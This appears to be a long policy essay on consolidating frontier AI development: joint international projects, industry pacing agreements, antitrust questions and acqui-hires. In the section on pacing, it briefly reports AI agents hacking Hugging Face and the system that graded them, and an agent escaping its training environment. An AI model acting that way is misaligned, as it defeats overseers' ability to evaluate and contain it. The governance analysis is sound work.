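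CERN has never had a monopoly on large particle accelerators. Its first one started up in 1959, and Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States had a slightly more powerful one running the following year. CERN's convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Governments would be unlikely to accept these terms for frontier AI, and publication would help other developers catch up. Because AI has so many military uses, Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable".

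Some versions of the idea would limit the laboratory to safety research. The laboratory could then make other developers' attempts safer without making any of its own, as long as its experiments didn't require training frontier models.

### An American-led partnership

Belfield instead examines a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and its allies contribute money in return for contracts and early access. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

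He considers giving the partners votes, but expects the United States to refuse any arrangement under which they could outvote it or cause gridlock. The American government would therefore make the decisions after consulting the others. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Allies could complain or leave, and leaving would matter because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry.

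Belfield argues that having to explain plans to allies would make it less likely that one leader makes a very risky decision alone. This would help with the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone. But allies without votes could not stop an American president who wanted to go ahead despite their objections. Belfield ranks the partnership against private companies and a national project on seven properties. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

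The partnership would begin with a pilot project that trains a frontier model while the companies continue their own work. This would add one developer at first, and the partnership would absorb the others later. Belfield would not ban private training runs. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else. The partnership would pass these chips on to licensed companies once it had bought the next generation.

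This would have worked better if frontier models still needed enormous numbers of the newest chips. Belfield assumed that they would, and predicted runs of 10^29 FLOP by about 2030. He also warned that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Algorithms have improved significantly, as Anthropic's 2026 models show. As in a national project, controlling the newest chips would therefore slow pioneers but do little to stop imitators.

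### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design with a single developer, in which only the consortium could develop advanced AI. Countries that signed the treaty would require cloud companies to block anyone else's training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would also restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't sign or comply.

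MAGIC would work at one isolated, heavily guarded site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Its researchers would first try to match existing models with systems they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable systems, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Because the consortium would have a stopping rule as well as a monopoly, it would not simply repeat the attempts that separate companies would have made. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, similarly argues that a global limit on compute would let the consortium work without a race.

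The proposal doesn't say who would apply the rule or decide that a system had been proved safe, and it has no voting system. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address political feasibility, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans. The threshold has also become much harder to enforce. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would have to cover a very large number of organisations.

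Even a well-guarded consortium could find it difficult to keep its research secret. If it found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, anyone who stole the method could use it to make the largest models far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

One alternative to a single site, attributed to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The network would preserve some variety of approach but give thieves more targets. Whether it counts as consolidation depends on what the laboratories may decide for themselves. If they all needed the same board's permission for a critical attempt, there would be one decision-maker. If their scientific independence let them train any model they liked, there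 could be as many as nine, more than the five leading American developers of 2026.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments have seriously discussed a world monopoly on a dangerous technology once before. In March 1946, a group advising the American government proposed that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and all plants that could make material for bombs. The group doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a peaceful plant from a military one. If the authority alone could run such plants, anyone else's plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. A monopoly on frontier training would simplify verification in the same way, because inspectors would only need to establish that a training run was happening outside the monopoly, not that it was dangerous.

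Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto in the Security Council. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the UN never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

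Better terms might not have saved the plan, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and may never have intended to give it up. Still, the quarrel shows that a country that is behind has to accept inspection, stop its own work while the leader keeps its advantage, and trust an authority that can outvote it. The gap in AI is narrower, since China has capable developers of its own, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. Each side would therefore have something to give up at the same time. That might make a bargain easier, but it also gives China less reason to accept American terms.

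### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, whose draft treaty appears in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He expects many of its details to be wrong. The draft borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members shared the cost, and an American company, Comsat, began with about 61% of the ownership and votes.

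MacAskill's project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four would be included for their role in making chips. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, would not be a founder but could invest under the name Chinese Taipei. Other countries, including China, could also buy shares. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would fund much larger training runs than those companies could carry out alone.

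The draft divides the project's equity as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

Votes are in proportion to equity, and the United States holds 52%. It could make ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a majority, and it could block any decision.

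Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values it may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15%, so all nine together would just reach two thirds, with 67%. If the eight had equal shares of about 1.9% and one refused, the total would fall to 65.1% and the United States would need votes from a later member. Later members would have at most 33%, even with the shares reserved for countries in good standing, so they could not block a proposal that all the founders supported.

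This balance depends on whether shares without votes count toward the total, which Forethought's draft leaves open. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded from the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. The same could happen at the start, before any later members had joined. MacAskill's summary of the design includes a requirement that would prevent this, the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits that requirement, so restoring it would be an important correction.

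Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore order a run on its own, as long as it followed a safety policy that two thirds of the votes had approved. A critical attempt can go wrong during training, so the safety policy would matter more than the vote on deployment.

The founders would also have physical means of control. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and each of the nine leaders could use kill switches in the data centres. Any founder could then stop a dangerous run, but could also stop a safe one by mistake. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 37%. That risk may be acceptable, since the project could usually resume later. But MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this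 arrangement, and suggests that each founder might instead be able to destroy only its own share of the chips. If the eight allies divided their half equally, each could remove about 6% of the total, which would slow a run without ending it.

To protect the model weights, the project would encrypt them and give each founder a part. MacAskill mentions one method, Shamir's secret sharing. To require six of nine founders, for example, a computer would hide the key in a random fifth-degree polynomial and give each founder one point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about it. This would protect stored weights from any small group of members, but not a model in use, because the chips have to work with the decrypted weights.

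Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval, and would have to show that any model they trained could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold, and would need to lower it, because even Grok 4's training run used only half that much. At 10^27 FLOP, the treaty would allow many companies to keep making frontier models, and the project would be an additional developer rather than a monopoly.

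MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Its allies could also threaten to withhold equipment or start a rival project. Countries outside the project that followed its rules would receive some of the profits and could buy access to its models, while those that broke them would lose all AI-related trade. Joining looks much less attractive for China, which could neither pass nor block a major decision even if it bought every share open to later members. The Soviet Union refused a similar loss of its veto in 1946.

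The original Intelsat gives some reason for optimism about sharing power. Its first arrangement was temporary, and the permanent one agreed in 1971 capped any member's vote at 40%. MacAskill likewise wants permanent terms to follow temporary ones, within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But by then the project might already have made its critical attempts, and an American government with AGI would need its partners less than Comsat did.

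Intelsat's history is less encouraging about whether a joint project can remain the only one. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own system, Intersputnik, and in 1984 President Reagan decided that private American satellites competing with Intelsat were in the national interest. Members had agreed to consult Intelsat before launching separate international systems, but that agreement did not stop them once competition looked profitable. The temptation to compete with an AI monopoly would be much stronger.

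MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly so that it could slow down once AI begins to speed up its own development, when even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. He still calls the project tentatively desirable, but has become more hesitant since writing the proposal. He now thinks this acceleration may be milder than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

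### A project only after a ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) rejects starting with a joint project, on the grounds that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, whether in a company or an international body. If each attempt is 90% likely to end in catastrophe, making one attempt instead of five lowers the risk only from nearly 100% to 90%.

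Their draft agreement would therefore ban everyone from training above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. It would be run by a council whose first members were the United States and China, and neither could outvote the other. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the chip limit would help enforce the training limit. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, which could otherwise make small runs dangerous.

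Even some older models exceed the plan's compute limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They think a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

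This plan ends with a joint project. The conditions for lifting the restrictions include a globally monitored project that "proceeds with due caution", agreement among experts that alignment methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The order matters because a project that starts under these conditions would have a lower risk of failure on its first critical attempt and no legal competitors.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines whether creating a joint global project would be a good condition for relaxing a limit on training compute. He rates possible conditions on four standards. He gives the global project a medium rating for how well it tracks the real risk, a high rating for whether everyone can verify it, and low ratings for preserving national sovereignty and for precedent in earlier treaties.

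A joint project would reduce risk only indirectly, by letting its members spend more on safety without losing a race. It would still need rules on when to train a more powerful model. It could also become stronger than any of the states that created it, and Finke expects few governments to want that. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to join.

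The high rating for verification seems generous. Anyone could see whether a project existed, but MIRI's condition also requires "due caution", and governments might disagree about that as much as they do about the danger. Finke recommends giving a new organisation five years to work out conditions that address the risks directly. If the members couldn't agree on conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end.

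### What governments have backed

Seven European governments are creating a joint AI laboratory without giving it a monopoly on frontier development. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create the laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will have initial funding of more than €1 billion and will work on frontier models from the second quarter of 2027, with the aim of relying less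 on American and Chinese companies.

EFAI is an attempt to join the race. President Macron told the Paris meeting that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. EFAI may not reach the frontier soon, since Anthropic was spending €1 billion on compute and infrastructure about every ten days in the third quarter of 2026. But if EFAI succeeds, one more organisation will be able to make a critical attempt.

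The European Union is also paying for computing capacity that several developers could use. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU has offered €10 billion towards seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were only as fast as H100s, one centre could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Shared hardware like this makes it cheaper for new developers to enter the field, unless the governments that pay for it also control what people train on it.

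International oversight has more support than a joint monopoly. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed levels of capability. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands among the signatories, all of which are founders in MacAskill's design. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, which are also founders in his design, did not sign, and neither did China, France or India. In the same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). None of MacAskill's project, the allied partnership or MIRI's agreement could begin without the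 United States.

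## Agreements that bind several developers to common limits

Under a common limit, developers remain separate companies but all accept the same restriction on what they build. This requires less than a joint project, which needs a new organisation with its own chips, staff and voting rules. If somebody has the authority to enforce the restriction, the developers share a stopping rule, and the number of critical attempts can fall without mergers. In autumn 2026 the heads of several leading American companies called for limits of this kind, though none had taken effect by December.

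### Ceilings and speed limits

A ceiling is a level of capability that nobody may exceed until they meet some condition. A speed limit restricts how fast anyone may improve. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 175 on an index of capability and a follower's scores 161. Under a ceiling of 180, the leader soon has to stop and the follower catches up. Under a speed limit of ten points a year, the follower stays 14 points behind if both improve as fast as allowed. Leaders therefore have a commercial reason to prefer speed limits, and followers to prefer ceilings.

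A low enough ceiling would prevent critical attempts while it held, but five developers waiting at the same ceiling might all make an attempt as soon as the authority raised it. If each attempt carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 41%, the same as with no ceiling. If the developers had used the wait to halve the risk of each attempt, the total would be 23%. If the authority also let one developer go first and allowed no more attempts after a success, the total would be 5%.

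Promises alone may not hold. If each of five companies had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five kept theirs would be 59%.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason was that progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

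He did not want to halt training. Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
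2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators in the first step could report a dangerous attempt but not stop it. They might still make restraint easier, since Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that rivals hold back more readily when they can see each other's progress.

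Amodei thought that one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current ones can deceive, cheat and hack. Yudkowsky could object that the models of 2026 are also too weak to teach researchers enough, since they are still weaker than one that could escape correction.

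According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Musk responded favourably. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly already in talks about safety. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as "fearmongering", and Trump indicated he wasn't interested.

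In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment set out what an agreement still lacked. The companies had not agreed what to limit, which could be model capabilities, the use of compute, or the share of resources that went into new systems. They also needed a way to check compliance, and the science of verification was young. The government would have to remove legal barriers and turn the agreement into law so that nobody could defect. Leicht warned that if even one major developer defected, almost as much risk would remain. Gan's model gives this some support, since one lab slowing down alone achieved far less than a rule for all three.

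OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for shared national and international standards under American leadership, with common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. But OpenAI's first goal in the post included building an automated AI researcher, and Amodei had been alarmed by AI that improves AI. These standards would help governments track how fast the companies were moving, but would not slow them down.

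Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, believed that Amodei was sincere but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are large. He also thought that evaluators would struggle to stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. Legislators could make the evaluators compulsory, as Amodei also wants, but the threat to their independence would remain unless somebody other than the companies paid them well.

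### What the White House accord binds

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text recommends four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

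1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company makes sure that its models don't hack other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

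Companies that followed these recommendations might notice a dangerous system sooner, but the accord sets no limit on capability or speed. Although a board committee could restrain its own company, the accord gives nobody the power to halt another company's training run.

The accord also does not oblige the companies to adopt the four layers. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the American government, examined its wording in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and no court or regulator could show that a company had broken that statement. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Martin also stressed that the accord leaves commercial incentives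 unchanged. Slowing down means moving money, staff and chips from capability to safety, which makes business sense only if a dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually follow. The regular meetings could be useful if they produced a common limit, but a common limit is also the kind of agreement between competitors most likely to break antitrust law.

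### Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals of November

In November Amodei followed his first essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation. Two of its five principles go beyond the framework Anthropic had published in June: a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The other three are risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

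In the same essay he argued that people can change the odds of disaster by training AI models carefully and holding them back when something looks wrong, so developing AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This strategy aims to lower the risk of each attempt rather than reduce the number of attempts. If careful work brought the risk down to 1% per attempt, five attempts would carry a combined risk of about 5%.

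Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will make its rivals more careful, and admits that by staying ahead Anthropic speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that making rivals more careful does not justify speeding up the field if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, as he believes they are. Amodei concedes that the example would still work to some extent if Anthropic were not in the lead, which weakens his case for staying ahead unless he thinks the leader's extra influence outweighs the extra speed.

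OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Their plan would therefore let everyone keep competing below a shared limit on capability, whereas under OpenAI's old charter the company would have stopped competing and helped a rival.

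The ceiling would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Like Pachocki, OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity as a common measure. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

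They also explained why they wanted shared limits. In September OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, which they said it did "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but if they all paused, their ranking would stay much the same.

However, Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty for breaking the rules. In a short commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right about its immediate effect, because no developer has to change anything. The principle could still matter if somebody applied it, because developers would then have to show that the next step was safe before taking it. A strict version might apply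 soon, given that Kaplan already accepts that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor.

Developers will probably find it hard to agree on the details. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed. Even if the companies chose one, they might not be allowed to adopt it.

### Would an agreement to slow down be a cartel?

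American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then tend to get less and pay more. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised each other to wait six months between models, a court could well see that as such an agreement. Concern for safety might not be a valid defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competition on price would lead to unsafe structures, and the court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

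Without an antitrust exemption, the companies can usually share safety research, develop common tests and lobby together for a law, and any of them can slow down by itself. They would mainly need an exemption to make promises to each other about pace. Amodei asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that the companies could work together on safety.

Martin thought Trump's signature on the accord could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not challenge it. That would be weak protection, because customers and state governments could still sue, and a later administration could decide to enforce the law. Companies that lose private antitrust cases pay three times the damages. Leicht notes an argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating, so the legal uncertainty also lets the government threaten any pact it dislikes.

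Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and want to structure the safety talks differently until Washington provides better leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable. Frontier companies compete largely by outspending one another, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. If five companies each spent $10 billion a quarter on compute, about as much as Anthropic does now, and agreed to cut that by a fifth, together they would save $10 billion a quarter. They would save the same amount whether they feared catastrophe or only wanted higher profits, so a regulator could not infer their motives from the agreement.

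A regulator could still examine the terms of such an agreement. A ceiling on capability leaves companies free to compete on price, and newcomers can catch up. A limit on the pace of development that starts from each company's present position is more suspect because it protects the leaders. Amodei says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that it would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Karpf complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the complaint has some merit here.

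Alternatively, the government could impose the limit. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so they need no antitrust exemption, and the law also covers companies that would never have signed a pact. Karpf favours government enforcement and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but it is a poor defence against a failed critical attempt because there might be no courts left to award damages. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want liability combined with regulation.

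Another option is a narrow antitrust exemption under government supervision. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and oversees. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. A similar agreement for AI could cover only limits on capability and exclude discussion of prices or customers. This would address most of the concern that developers would form a cartel, though only an administration that wanted slower progress would sponsor it. The case against a blanket exemption is much stronger, since the public would have to trust the companies to use it only for safety.

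### Plan A and dozens of frontier companies

An agreement among American companies would leave out China. *AI 2040* proposes a more ambitious deal, Plan A, which came out in July 2026, before the debate over pacing. Under it, the United States and China would agree to make AI research public and have developers scale up their models slowly. Dozens of companies could reach the frontier.

Plan A favors having more frontier developers, even though each additional one may add a chance of catastrophe. This makes more sense once a common limit has removed most of the reward for racing. If research is public, a company can't build up a long secret lead, and slow scaling gives the others time to catch up. Unlike a single project, this arrangement would prevent any one company from getting far enough ahead to dominate the rest, and would let many more people look for flaws in the methods that everyone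 used.

However, public research also helps developers outside the deal, who could use the published methods to train capable models with fewer chips. And when the limit rises to a critical level, risk still accumulates with each attempt. If 30 companies each made one attempt with an independent 1% risk, the combined risk would be 26%. To keep the total at 2%, each attempt could carry a risk of at most about 0.07%. The total might be lower if all the companies used the same published methods, since their systems would then tend to succeed or fail together. Alternatively, the two governments could let one company make the first critical attempt while the others waited, but someone would have to choose which company went first.

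One objection to Plan A is that it doesn't specify who decides when the next step in slow scaling is safe, what evidence they need, or what happens if Washington and Beijing disagree. The rule for handling disagreement makes a large difference. Suppose a step would be harmful and each government has an independent 16% chance of wrongly judging it safe, as in the example of the unilateralist's curse. The chance of a mistaken approval is 29% if either government can approve the step alone, but 2.6% if both must agree.

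Requiring both governments to approve a step can also block safe ones. If each government is equally likely to misjudge a safe step, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 29%. For critical attempts, blocking a safe step is probably the better error, because the governments can reconsider it later. But repeated vetoes would strain the agreement, especially if one side suspected the other of using them to catch up. The objection is serious, though the proposal could address it by adding a rule that requires joint approval and regular reviews of blocked steps.

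### Is a common rule consolidation under another name?

In the 2024 debate about a single Western project, the reader on LessWrong counted a government halting the other companies as centralisation, and Davidson did not. The reader's view fits a binding limit better if what matters is how many parties can independently decide to make a critical attempt. Five companies that all need the same authority's permission cannot go ahead on their own judgement, even though they have separate owners, staff and products.

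A voluntary limit is different because each company can withdraw from it. The proposals of 2026 vary a good deal in this respect:

| Arrangement | What it would limit | Who could stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | Only the developer itself |
| Amodei's outline for a law | The speed of progress | The government |
| OpenAI's proposal | Capability relative to people | Not specified |
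| Plan A | The speed of scaling | The American and Chinese governments, by an unsettled procedure |

A binding limit also differs from a merger in who approves an attempt. In a single project, the people who want to make an attempt may also be the ones who approve it, whereas under a common limit an attempt needs both a willing company and a willing authority. Suppose again that anyone who considers a harmful plan has an independent 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one company goes ahead is 58% with five unregulated companies, compared with 16% for a single project. With five companies under one authority that judges the plan once, the chance is about 9%, because at least one company and the authority must both be wrong.

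That advantage over a single project depends on the authority reaching its own judgement. If it relied on the companies' tests and on experts who hoped to work for them, it would tend to make the same mistakes as the companies, and the risk could rise to 16%.

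## Mergers, acqui-hires and exits since 2023

Since 2023, AI companies have bought one another and hired away whole research teams, and some have stopped developing frontier models. They did so for commercial reasons, not to limit critical attempts. Other companies have caught up with the frontier, and more companies now develop frontier models than at the start of 2023.

### How an acqui-hire works

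Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 is the best-documented example. Inflection was a two-year-old start-up that trained its own large models and ran a chatbot called Pi. It had raised about $1.3 billion less than a year earlier, according to NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, investigated the deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists its parts:

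1. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
2. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which means that Inflection could still license the technology to others.
3. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. It increased Inflection's existing line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
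5. Some of the staff it had hired gave Inflection technical support for a transition period.

Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't need all of Inflection, because it already had a chatbot and had no use for Pi's users or trademark. It reportedly paid $650 million for the licence. Inflection remained independent but lost most of the people who could have built its next model.

### Why merger review can miss these deals

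In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before they complete a large acquisition. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that an acqui-hire usually escapes this requirement because the Federal Trade Commission doesn't count a non-exclusive licence as an asset, whatever it costs, and companies don't have to report hiring people. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia could therefore pay $20 billion for a licence from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hire Groq's founder and core engineers without notifying the agencies.

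Under one rule, the agencies must ignore any device that companies use to avoid notification and judge the substance of the deal. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia might have broken this rule in its deal with Groq. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks the rule doesn't apply. In earlier cases, the buyer had hidden a purchase behind a bank or paid in full before asking for clearance. Canon, for example, paid $6.1 billion for rights to a Toshiba subsidiary in March 2016 and took formal control that December. An acqui-hire has no delayed second step, and Groq could still license its technology to others. The firm accepts that the rule might apply if a start-up granted a licence and then dissolved, because the licence would then be exclusive in practice.

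The agencies can still challenge a deal after it closes, but by then the team has moved, and a court can't easily order researchers back to their old employer.

### What the regulators found

The CMA decided it could review the Inflection deal because a team and its know-how can count as a business. It cleared the deal in September 2024, nearly six months after the announcement. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of chatbot use in Britain and had failed to keep its users, and competitors didn't regard it as a serious threat.

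That test is sensible for protecting customers but poor for counting frontier developers, because a company with hardly any customers can still make a critical attempt if it has enough chips and good researchers.

The CMA also examined partnerships between AI developers and the cloud companies that fund them. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). It also found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy. The law firm Weil reports that the CMA reached this finding mainly because Anthropic's computing and distribution agreements with Google were not exclusive. If the CMA was right, Google probably couldn't stop Anthropic from making a critical attempt, and the two companies still decide independently whether to make one.

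American officials have reached fewer conclusions. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the rights that Microsoft, Amazon and Google gained by investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, including consultation, control and exclusivity rights. It does not assess whether anyone broke the law. FTC staff warned in the report that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers.

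In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires. The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that regulators had not unwound any by then. In June Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting the deals before they closed and was studying whether its powers were enough. Conventional mergers also became easier. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more permissive climate for American technology deals in the first half of the year.

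### The main deals

Several of the prices below come from press reports, because the companies did not publish them.

| Date | Deal | Price | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft hired most of Inflection's team | $650 million | Trained large models and ran a chatbot |
| June 2024 | Amazon hired Adept's co-founders and part of its team | About $330 million | Trained models to operate software |
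| August 2024 | Google hired Character.AI's founders and some researchers | About $2.7 billion | Trained models for chatbots that play characters |
| March 2025 | xAI bought X | $33 billion in shares | Ran a social network |
| June 2025 | Meta hired Scale AI's founder and bought 49% of the company | $14.3 billion | Prepared training data |
| July 2025 | Google hired Windsurf's founders and some researchers | About $2.4 billion | Made a coding tool |
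| February 2026 | SpaceX bought xAI | $250 billion in shares | Trained frontier models |
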